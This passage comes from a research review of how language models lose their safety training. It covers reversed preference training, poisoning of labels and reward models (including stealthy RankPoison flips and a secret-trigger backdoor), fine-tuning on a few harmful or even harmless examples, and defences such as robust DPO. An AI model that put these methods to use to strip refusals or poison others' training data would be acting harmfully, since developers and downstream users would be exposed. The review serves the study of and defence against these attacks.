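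The models mostly kept their general ability. Their average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense was 74.7 before training, 73.6 after ORPO, 75.7 after DPO and 68.5 after LoRA. The drop after LoRA was partly due to Llama 3.1 no longer following the answer format that the tests required. No method caused a collapse like that of Llama-2-Chat 13B, although these tests don't measure helpfulness in conversation.

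### How many examples each method needed

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with between 1 and 30 examples per category. With one example per category, 13 in total, LoRA imitation made every model except Gemma 2 much less safe. The scores for LoRA imitation levelled off at about five examples per category. This result concerns harmful fine-tuning, not reversed preferences, because LoRA imitation never used the refusals.

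ORPO improved more gradually with more data but ended higher. DPO stayed largely ineffective at every dataset size, up to 390 examples. Its scores should have risen with more examples if too little data were the only problem. The flat result is consistent with DPO barely updating the model once its loss on each pair is low, although a larger dataset might still have had some effect.

The data also influenced which kinds of harm the models would help with. The four models started with very different strengths and weaknesses, but after effective training their unsafety scores by category were similar, with high scores for malware and fraud and low scores for legal and health advice. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers in the malware category resembled one another most, while the legal answers were among the most varied. They suggest that repetitive examples are easier to learn. Alternatively,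 the judges may rarely consider legal or health advice unsafe.

### What changed inside Gemma 2

To see why the methods differed, Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Gemma 2 with one harmful question. This technique converts a model's intermediate state at each layer into words as if that layer were the last.

In the original model, the later layers (27 to 42) consistently produced refusal words such as "sorry" and "apologize". LoRA imitation left this pattern almost unchanged, which fits its score of 0.09. After reversed DPO, the apologies weakened, but hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" replaced them, and the model still did not move towards an answer. After ORPO, words related to the harmful subject appeared from layer 30 onwards.

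Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO only suppresses the refusal, while ORPO also builds an alternative. ORPO's comparison term lowers the probability of the refusal, and its imitation term teaches the model what to write instead. The explanation is plausible and agrees with the scores, but the images cover only one question, and nobody altered those layers to check that they cause the refusals.

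Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test of whether reversal is symmetrical. They trained Llama 3.1 with ORPO on the reversed triplets, then on the same triplets with the labels swapped back, and alternated for five rounds. The two kinds of training did not cancel. Each harmful round left the model slightly less unsafe than the previous harmful round had, and each safety round left it slightly less safe than the previous safety round had. The ideal derivation predicts exact cancellation, but it assumes DPO's objective, complete training and a reference model that changes with each round, so there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for ORPO.

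### Both studies made their own pairs

Yi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both built their own preference pairs from published harmful questions, rather than swapping the labels in a released preference set. Yi and colleagues paired published compliant answers with refusals from the target model. Zhang and colleagues generated the compliant answers and added refusals to match.

These pairs are much tidier than those in HH-RLHF, where few of the answers marked as harmless are refusals. Training on HH-RLHF with its labels swapped would therefore rarely target refusal. It could be less effective than the experiments with home-made pairs, and it could also damage the model's coherence more, since some of the newly chosen answers would be poor.

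The home-made pairs are more relevant to what an attacker can do without a released preference set. Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to that of an attacker, who might take public questions and have a language model write both answers. The refusals are the easiest part to obtain, because a safety-trained model produces them on request. Neither experiment used the released collections' human comparisons, which cost the most to gather.

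### Reversing a reward model

An attacker could also reverse the preferences of a reward model. Developers often download published reward models, so a reversed one could affect many later models. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), Puri and Prakash tested this in October on two strong open reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

The training data were 1,000 synthetic pairs of answers to ordinary requests for advice, either all medical or all financial. In each pair, one answer was sound and the other was plausible but harmful, such as advice to delay care that a patient needed. The researchers marked the harmful answer as chosen. A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered eight areas of advice, so that a reward model could not succeed just by recognizing the style of the training data.

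Before training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medical data, it did so in 87.6% of test pairs. For financial data, the paper gives both 95.5% and 97.6%. The preference spread well beyond the training subject, including to legal, career and home-safety advice. Puri and Prakash also trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen. This model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs.

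They then used the harmful pairs on the ordinary chat models that the reward models were built from. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer, with the range covering the medical and financial data. A chat model counted as favouring the harmful answer when that answer had the higher average log-probability per token.

| Base model | Chat model before training | After imitation | After reversed DPO | Reward model after reversal |
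|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 54.2–56.1% | 66.8–71.2% | 87.6–95.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.5% | 46.3–47.4% | 30.0–30.9% | 91.5–95.7% |

The form of the loss may partly explain this gap. A reward model trains on −log σ of the difference between two answers' current scores. The Llama-based model initially scored sound answers about 37 points higher on average, so on a typical reversed pair the loss started near 37 and the gradient weight started near its maximum of one. The weight would stay high until the two scores were nearly equal. In DPO, by contrast, the margin starts at zero whatever the model's original preference.

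Puri and Prakash also asked the chat models eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training subjects. A language model judge classified between 1.2% and 8% of the answers as misaligned after imitation, and none of 800 after reversed DPO. DPO had changed which answer the Llama model rated as more probable without visibly changing what it wrote, so studies that report only rankings may not show how a model's written answers change. However, the questions test for a broad change of character, and a model could pass them and still give bad medical advice.

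Standard testing might not reveal a reversed reward model. On RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial training and to 78.5 after the medical training. Both versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model. Their scores on safety questions fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points but remained at 85 or above, so the training had taught something narrower than a general preference for harm, closer to a preference for bad advice that sounds reasonable.

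The reversal happened in two stages. A reward model computes its score from the activation, a list of numbers, at the final token. In the Llama-based model, training first brought the activations for sound and harmful answers much closer together, reducing the angle between them from 27.6° to about 3.5°. The politeness control showed nearly the same change. Training on the harmful data, but not on the control data, then moved the activations for harmful answers slightly closer to the direction that produces a high score. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the activations for the two kinds of answer were already close together, but the model preferred the harmful answer in at most about 8% of pairs. It is unknown whether the first stage is necessary for the second.

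Puri and Prakash did not train a chat model with a reversed reward model, so they did not show that the harm would carry over to the chat model. The 2019 accident shows that reinforcement learning on a reversed reward can change what a model writes, but the model in that case, GPT-2, had no safety training to overcome. Puri and Prakash's pairs also contained no refusals, so their study is more informative about preferences in general than about removing a model's habit of refusing.

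### Poisoning someone else's training

An attacker who uses label-flip poisoning has to avoid detection and usually can't control the training method, unlike someone who trains their own copy of a model on reversed pairs. The advantage for the attacker is that the poisoned model reaches other people's users.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) altered labels in an early version of PKU-SafeRLHF, a released safety dataset. They wanted the trained model to stay about as safe as before but write longer answers, which would cost users more if a provider charged by length. The attacker they considered was a dishonest annotator who could change only the rankings.

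RankPoison starts with pairs in which the rejected answer is longer, and keeps those where a clean reward model gives the two answers similar scores. Flipping a label changes the loss on a pair by exactly the difference between the two scores, so flipping a close pair does little damage to what the reward model learns about safety. Among the remaining pairs, the method flips those with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

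| Labels | Average answer length (tokens) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.1 | 7.41% |
| 5% flipped at random among the candidates | 73.5 | 13.65% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 85.6 | 9.90% |

The random flips are more relevant to safety. They nearly doubled the share of harmful answers even though 95% of the labels were still correct. The size of the effect is hard to predict from theory. In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer the safe answer, flipping a random 5% of labels would shrink the reward gap only from about 2.2 to 1.8. But reinforcement learning can magnify small differences in reward, and these flips all favoured longer answers, so they were not spread evenly. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.92% to 69.86%, so a developer who monitored only that figure would have missed the change.

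Even so, 13.65% is far below the rates that follow full reversal or imitation. Poisoning weakened the model's safety training, but the model still did not comply with most requests. An attack can be more damaging if it applies only under certain conditions. According to Wang and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added a secret trigger to some prompts and flipped the labels on those prompts to favor harmful answers. Anyone who knew the trigger could then get the trained model to comply.

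Later work has varied the models under attack and the attacker's position. Fu and colleagues introduced PoisonBench in 2024 to compare how vulnerable different models are to poisoning during preference learning. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a dishonest platform that trains models on its users' data. In the paper's example, a user wants to reduce hate speech. The platform uses a hidden classifier to find the user's preference pairs that involve hate speech, then flips some or all of their labels before training the reward model.

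When every targeted label was flipped, accuracy fell from 65.74% to 59.08% for a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, and from 66.65% to 63.36% for one based on the smallest GPT-2. When a quarter were flipped, accuracy fell by about two points and one point, respectively. A user who had never seen the clean result would have little reason to suspect tampering. Entezami and Naseh report that the attack steered language models towards undesirable behaviour in the targeted areas. But these reward models were weak even with clean data, and their accuracy did not always fall as the share of flipped labels rose, so the smaller differences may be noise.

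### Robust DPO as a defence

The researchers who calculated the minimum number of flips needed for an attack on DPO later used the same mathematics for a defence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, again study log-linear models, where flipping one label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of the shift is

s = β · ‖ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)‖

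where ψ is the list of features that describes an answer. The value of s is the same whichever answer has the "chosen" label. A developer can therefore calculate how much damage a flip would do to each pair without knowing which labels the attacker has changed.

In the first version of the defence, Trim-K, the developer assumes that the attacker has flipped at most K labels and removes the K pairs with the largest values of s. Any flips that remain can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), where N is the number of pairs in the original dataset and δ is the largest value of s among the remaining pairs. With 160,000 pairs and up to 48,000 flips, that is about 0.43δ. Discarding honest data adds to the total error. The second version, Soft-Trim-K, reduces the weight of the most sensitive pairs instead of removing them, which loses less information but gives weaker protection against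 an attack on those pairs.

Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 training labels (30%) in Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset unrelated to safety. They used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the most sensitive pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This test favours Trim-K because Trim-K removes the same pairs that the attacker flipped.

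Trimming helped much less against a second attack, whose flips were chosen to move the model towards a particular target. When Yang and colleagues combined both versions of trimming with a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters, the divergence was 0.118 for Trim-K and 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty and no trimming.

The defence depends on a good estimate of K. If the attacker flips more labels than the developer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, and if the estimate is too high, the developer discards honest data unnecessarily. In further tests that included HH-RLHF, the versions with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped, but at lower rates losing data could do more harm than the attack. The main results come from simple models built on fixed text features, with only preliminary tests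 on small nonlinear ones, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a full language model. The method offers no protection against people who reverse their own copies of the data, since they control the training and can leave the defence out.

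## Experiments that fine-tune on a small number of harmful examples

Someone who controls a model's training does not need preference pairs to remove its safety training. In October 2023, two groups of researchers showed that fine-tuning a chat model on about 100 harmful examples, and in one case only 10, removed most of its refusals. One group generated its own examples, and the other took them from Anthropic's red-team release.

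### Shadow alignment with attacker-made data

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, wanted to show how cheaply an attacker could build the training data. They had GPT-4 write questions that OpenAI's usage policy did not allow it to answer. An older OpenAI model, which still answered such questions, wrote two answers to each. This produced 23,384 question-answer pairs in 13 categories. The researchers picked small, varied sets from these, including a set of 100 that they checked by hand, correcting some grammar.

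The researchers left illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of the training data, then tested the models on 200 questions from those three categories. They used a program to remove the obvious refusals and read the remaining answers themselves, because some models refused at first and then answered anyway.

The table shows results for eight models from five organisations, each trained on 100 examples. The violation rate, a measure of attack success, is the share of test questions that a model answered. General ability is the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, reading in several languages, comprehension and common sense.

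| Model | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon-Instruct 7B | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 13B | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| InternLM-Chat 7B | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
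| Vicuna 7B | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

The result for Llama-2-Chat 7B agrees with Yi and colleagues' finding that imitation works on this model where reversed DPO fails.

Average ability scores changed by no more than about one point, except for InternLM's, which rose by 2.6. Some individual scores changed more, with Baichuan2-Chat 7B losing 6.3 points on common sense and gaining 7.9 on reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have restricted some abilities that fine-tuning restored, though a change in the format of the models' answers could have had a similar effect.

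They also varied the number of examples for Llama-2-Chat 13B. The violation rate was 0.0% with no examples, 93.0% with 50, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with 500 or 2,000. Since the smallest set had 50 examples, these results do not show where the refusals began to fail. Larger sets also lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, so an attacker would gain little from using more than 100.

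Although the test and training questions came from separate categories, they were not fully independent. GPT-4 wrote both sets, so they probably had a similar style. The training categories also included fraud and physical harm, which overlap with illegal activity.

The training data consisted of single questions in English, but fine-tuning also made the models refuse less in other languages. On machine-translated versions of the test, Llama-2-Chat 13B answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, and Baichuan2-Chat 13B answered 88.0% in Chinese and 97.0% in French. Before fine-tuning, these rates were between 7.0% and 19.5%, although the paper's text and table disagree slightly on the exact figures. Llama-2-Chat 13B had refused every question in English but answered nearly a fifth of them in translation, so its safety training was already weaker in other languages.

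Two annotators also continued 30 conversations in which the first answer had been unsafe. The second answer was unsafe in 28 of them, and the share of unsafe answers fell slightly over the next two turns.

### Ten to a hundred examples from Anthropic's release

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took sets of 10, 50 or 100 examples from Anthropic's red-team conversations. They cut each example down to a single harmful request and its answer, and checked by hand that all were harmful. They trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on their own machines and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service.

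The test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. None of the instructions appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
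| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on ten examples weakened safety nearly as much as training on a hundred, and cost less than $0.20. Llama-2-Chat 7B needed more examples, but the effect levelled off at 50. Qi and colleagues tested the models with an instruction to do whatever users asked, and included it both before and after training, so that instruction alone cannot explain the change. OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not stop the training at the time, and Qi and colleagues told the company about their results before publishing them. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened safety, but less.

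For Llama-2-Chat 7B after 100 examples, Yang and colleagues report a figure of 98.5% and Qi and colleagues report 80.0%. Much of the gap may come from the measures, because Yang and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal, while Qi and colleagues counted only those with the highest harm score. When Yang and colleagues had two people rate the 13B model's answers for harm on a five-point scale, 76% received the top rating, 18% the next one down, 4% the middle one and 2% the second lowest. That 76% is close to Qi and colleagues' 80.0%, although the models and the raters were different. The length of training also differed, so the comparison is not evidence that either the home-made data or the released data worked better.

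Both studies show that an attacker needs only a small fraction of a released collection. Ten examples are less than 0.03% of Anthropic's red-team conversations, and one person could write that many in an afternoon.

### Results on newer models

Developers have changed how they train models for safety since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 were released. In 2026, several groups repeated the experiment on somewhat newer models.

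In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained six models on smaller sets of 5 to 100 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, with three runs for each size. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was coherent and contained a standard refusal phrase. The table shows the share of harmful AdvBench requests that each model refused, with ranges across runs.

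| Model | Before training | After a small dose | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92–96% | 0–5% (5 examples) | 0% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 91–94% | 5–13% (10 examples) | 0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99–100% | 1–5% (25 examples) | 1–6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99–100% | 10–18% (25 examples) | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97–99% | 0–2% (25 examples) | 0–1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 99–100% | Inconsistent (5 and 10 examples) | 0–2% |

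Some models stopped refusing at even lower doses than the small ones in the table. In a separate set of runs, Yi stopped refusing after 5 examples, and Qwen did after 10 in two of three runs. OLMo 2 13B mostly stopped refusing after 10 examples in one set of runs but kept refusing in another, so results at these doses can depend on which examples the attacker picks.

Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 come from the same pre-trained model, but Meta did the later training for Llama and the Allen Institute for AI did it for Tulu. Five examples were enough to overcome Llama's refusals, whereas Tulu still refused a good share of requests after 10 and needed about 25. The later training therefore seems to affect how many examples an attacker needs. The difference offers little protection, because 25 examples are nearly as easy to get as 5, and after 100 examples all six models had almost stopped refusing. At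 that point, a safety classifier from Meta rated between 84% and 98% of their answers as unsafe.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) trained Llama 3 8B on 400 conversations in each run and varied how many were harmful. The harmful conversations came from a published dataset, and the rest were ordinary. A language model then scored each trained model's answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 to 1.

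| Harmful share of the 400 conversations | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.11 |
| 0% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

All of the increase came between 0% and 20% harmful conversations. The ordinary conversations were longer, so at 20%, harmful answers made up only 7% of the text that the model learned to imitate. A large majority of harmless data did not weaken the effect. The real threshold could be much lower than 20%, because that was the lowest share tested above zero and it still meant 80 harmful conversations, while 5 were enough for Llama 3.1.

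The paper also gives a spread for each score, which probably reflects differences between the 40 requests. The paper describes it as variation between training runs, but it reports a spread of ±0.30 even for the model before any training. The small differences among the harmful shares are therefore hard to interpret, but the jump from 0.12 to 0.86 is far too large to be noise.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), Tian, Li and colleagues trained five code-writing models on 300 harmful pairs from a general collection. Across three sets of requests for malicious code, the average attack success rate rose from 52% to 95%. The average starting rate was already high, so the effect is clearest in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which went from 8% to 98% on one of the three sets.

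Tian and colleagues also trained that model on two collections of the same size that dealt only with computer security. Both weakened its refusals to write malicious code, but the general collection weakened them more on all three sets of requests. This agrees with the 2023 result on untrained categories, in that training on one kind of harm makes a model more willing to help with others.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are much larger, and many of them reason at length before answering. The results so far do not show how many harmful examples it would take to remove safety training from these newer models.

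### Why so few examples are enough

The models in the shadow alignment experiment were fine-tuned on no examples from the malware category, yet they then answered questions about malware using information learned before fine-tuning. The examples trained them to stop refusing. Because the models already answered harmless requests, they only had to stop treating harmful ones as an exception.

On this view, refusal is a shallow behaviour, and the model keeps the knowledge beneath it. That would explain why general ability hardly changed, and why 100 examples could undo Meta's safety training of Llama 2, which used roughly 100,000 examples by Yang and colleagues' count. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that 13 examples were enough for three of their four models. Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023, describing the changes made by safety training as "relatively surface-level".

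Researchers have looked for the same pattern inside the models using probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe is commonly scored by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Tian and colleagues found that in three of the code models, probes on the later layers still scored above 0.97 after harmful fine-tuning, even though the models then complied with at least 97% of one set of harmful requests. The activations still contained the information needed to refuse, but it no longer led to a refusal.

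Most of what the probes detect was there before safety training began, so its survival is weak evidence that any of the safety training remains. Lee and colleagues fitted probes to pre-trained models that had never had safety training, and these scored between 0.91 and 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for probes on the finished chat models. Even a classifier that used only the words in the request scored about 0.84.

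A second experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence that some of the safety training remains after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues ran the original Llama 3.1 8B and a fine-tuned copy on the same text, and replaced the copy's activations at one layer with the original's for every word of the answer. The copy refused at most 5% of harmful requests when they did this at layer 12 of 32, between 77% and 91% at layer 15, and at least 90% from layer 18 onwards.

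The copy's upper layers could therefore still produce refusals, although fine-tuning had changed them too. This suggests that most of the damage was in the lower layers, which compute the upper layers' input. But the transplanted activations carry everything the original model has computed by that point, which may include whether to refuse. If so, the upper layers only had to turn that result into text.

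In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) describe more extensive damage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten synthetic harmful examples and tracked a small group of directions in its activations that are associated with refusing. Harmful requests activated these directions less as training went on. The directions also shifted, so the mechanism itself had changed, not only how much the model used it. The attack success rate rose along with these changes, but that doesn't establish that they caused the rise. If their account is right, refusal may be easy to disrupt even if it isn't neatly separate from the rest of the model.

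*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt of Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that reasons before it answers, without changing its parameters. The model gave no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions it completed, and it left another 46 unanswered because it ran out of space while still reasoning. This suggests that training on harmful examples can have an effect that putting the same number in a prompt does not, but it is only indirect evidence because the test concerned medical answers rather than refusals.

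### Is safety training only a few words deep?

One explanation for the thinness is that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, a finding Lee and colleagues attribute to a 2025 paper by Qi and others. A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before. A pre-trained model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is most likely to follow an apology, and help an agreeable opening. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens, and harmful fine-tuning can succeed by changing them back.

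An invented example shows how much the opening of a response could matter. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 95% of harmful requests. It goes on to comply in 1% of those cases and in 80% of the others, so it complies with about 5% of requests overall (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80). If fine-tuning reduces refusal openings from 95% to 5% and changes nothing else, the model complies with about 76%.

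The September study comes close to testing this. Llama 3 8B had an average harm score of 0.09 when given harmful requests directly. When it was also given the first words of a compliant answer to continue, it scored 0.59 without any training. A version of the same model with its refusals removed scored 0.76 on direct requests, so the opening words alone closed about three quarters of the gap. The remaining quarter may mean that some of the safety training acts later in the answer.

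The results for code models also fit the explanation. Tian and colleagues added up the probabilities of 22 typical refusal openings. The total was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning, depending on the model, and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. This evidence is weaker because any training that stops a model from refusing would make refusal openings less likely, no matter which part of the answer the original safety training had changed.

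The same paper also has the best evidence against the explanation. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on one of the computer-security collections, then tested it on 110 harmful requests. For every request, the estimated probability that the model would open with a refusal was still at least 0.3. Yet in 83 cases it began by refusing and then produced harmful content, including 22 of the 32 requests for which that probability was at least 0.9.

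In terms of the invented example, this model kept its refusal openings but became much more likely to comply after them. If 95% of answers still open with a refusal and the chance of complying afterwards rises from 1% to 76%, the model again complies with about 76% of requests. We therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether a model lost its refusal openings or became more likely to comply after them. Qwen2.5-Coder may have suffered both kinds of damage, depending on the data, since training on the general collection reduced its rate of refusal openings from 0.86 to 0.05. The two measurements used different requests, so they are not exactly comparable.

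Tian and colleagues then tried to protect the models during harmful fine-tuning. When they kept only the first token's probabilities close to their original values, the average attack success rate was 72%, compared with 95% without protection. Training the models on a complete refusal, without that constraint, reduced it to 43%. The limited benefit of protecting the first token suggests that refusal does not depend entirely on how a response opens.

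These results show that harmful fine-tuning can also change what comes after a refusal opening, so a model can lose its safety while still appearing to refuse. Yang and colleagues saw such answers in 2023, so they read the answers themselves. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count these answers as safe and underestimate the damage. The results don't settle where safety training acts in a model before harmful fine-tuning. In that model, a refusal opening may nearly always lead to a full refusal, consistent with the explanation.

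### Whether the answers would help anyone

The scores in these experiments measure whether a model is willing to answer and how harmful the answer looks, but not whether the answer is correct. GPT-4, or a human rater without specialist knowledge, could give the top harm score to detailed instructions that would not work. This matters a great deal for weapons or sophisticated malware, but little for hate speech, which needs no technical accuracy.

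A model with a low refusal rate may still give useless answers, a limitation that also applies to the keyword-matching judge in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. Lee and colleagues compared their refusal count with the results of Meta's safety classifier on 91,090 answers, including many from models with some form of protection. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 answers. Of these, 92% contained no refusal phrase but were classified as safe.

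The general ability scores give some indirect evidence about the quality of the harmful answers. A model that does as well as before on tests of knowledge and reasoning can presumably also apply what it knows to harmful requests. But those tests mostly cover school and university subjects, and the models were small. Llama-2-Chat 13B kept its modest abilities, scoring 54.6% on the main knowledge test before harmful fine-tuning and 54.5% after.

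Harmful fine-tuning lowered the code models' average pass rate on ordinary programming tasks from 42% to 38%. It also raised their refusal rate on safe questions that merely sound dangerous from 4% to 59%. The increase is strange because the models had just learned to comply with nearly everything, and it conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that their fine-tuned models refused none of the safe questions from the same benchmark. The two groups used different judges and training data, either of which could explain the conflict.

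A violation rate of 99.5% shows that a fine-tuned model has stopped refusing, but not whether it makes serious harm easier. To find that out, specialists would have to check its answers for accuracy. Researchers could also give people a harmless task that needs similar skills, and compare those who use the model with those who have only a search engine.

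## Safety lost without harmful answers in the training data

An attacker may not need harmful answers, whether published or home-made. Chat models have lost their refusals after training on ordinary instructions, and even after preference training meant to make them refuse more often. An attacker with the right pair of models can skip training.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions

In 2023, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat 7B on public datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday requests with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. They used the same test and judge as for their harmful examples, and the table again shows the share of answers with the highest harm score.

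| Model | Dataset | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

A hundred harmful examples had raised the same measure to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. The increase from ordinary data was 14% to 29% as large. The loss of safety varied by category, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning among the weakest in every run. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have erased some of the models' safety training, or that training for helpfulness may make refusals less likely.

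Newer models can lose much more safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 2024 chat models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, updating all the parameters or training only a small adapter (LoRA). The table shows the attack success rate on Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25%.

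| Model and training | Attack success: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all parameters | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

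The large safety losses came with a loss of general ability. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama model did little better than guessing on MMLU. Fine-tuning on harmful answers usually left general ability almost unchanged, and it also worked through an adapter, as Zhang and colleagues found with the same Llama model. An attacker who wants a capable model would still do better with harmful examples.

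One popular explanation for the loss of safety is that a few unusual examples pull the parameters in a direction that conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on only the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Attack success on the Llama model still reached 52.7%, or 66.7% when a second measure of conflict was used to choose the examples, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Unusual examples therefore make the loss worse but are not necessary for it.

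Guo and colleagues argue instead that the model still recognizes harmful requests and that fine-tuning disrupts the last steps that turn recognition into a refusal. For their main causal evidence, they took a version of Llama with extra safety training and transplanted its final-layer activations into the fine-tuned copy at the first word of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so a transplant there would restore most of the preference wherever in the model the damage was.

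Not every study finds a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four small models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. The models were generally most accurate at the end of training, so a developer would probably use the final version. Harmfulness tended to rise early in training and then fall. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average.

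Some apparent losses of safety were errors by the judge, Llama Guard. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model often replied to harmful requests with a single character, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. It could make similar errors with models damaged by other kinds of fine-tuning.

Training settings also affect how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing better settings. Careful fine-tuning therefore often avoids the large loss of safety training that ordinary fine-tuning can cause.

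### Which harmless data do damage

If ordinary data sometimes do little harm, the content of the examples may matter less than how they change the model. In October, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed such an account, based on how the model would have responded to each training request before fine-tuning. If it would have answered anyway, the example does little to weaken its refusals. If it tends to refuse the request and the training data supply an answer, the example trains it to answer instead, even if both the request and the answer are harmless.

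Harmful fine-tuning also teaches the model to stop refusing, but it uses harmful requests, which a safety-trained model nearly always refuses. On this account, the two kinds of data differ in which requests the model learns to stop refusing, and the danger depends on how far that change extends to other requests.

To test this, Wang and colleagues made four sets of 100 harmless examples with identical answers. Only the wording of the requests differed, which changed how often Llama 3.1 8B refused them before training. A language model then scored the trained models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

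| Training requests refused before training | Average harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The untrained model scored 1.01, and a model trained on the same examples in their original wording scored 1.00. The steady rise supports the account, but each result comes from a single training run.

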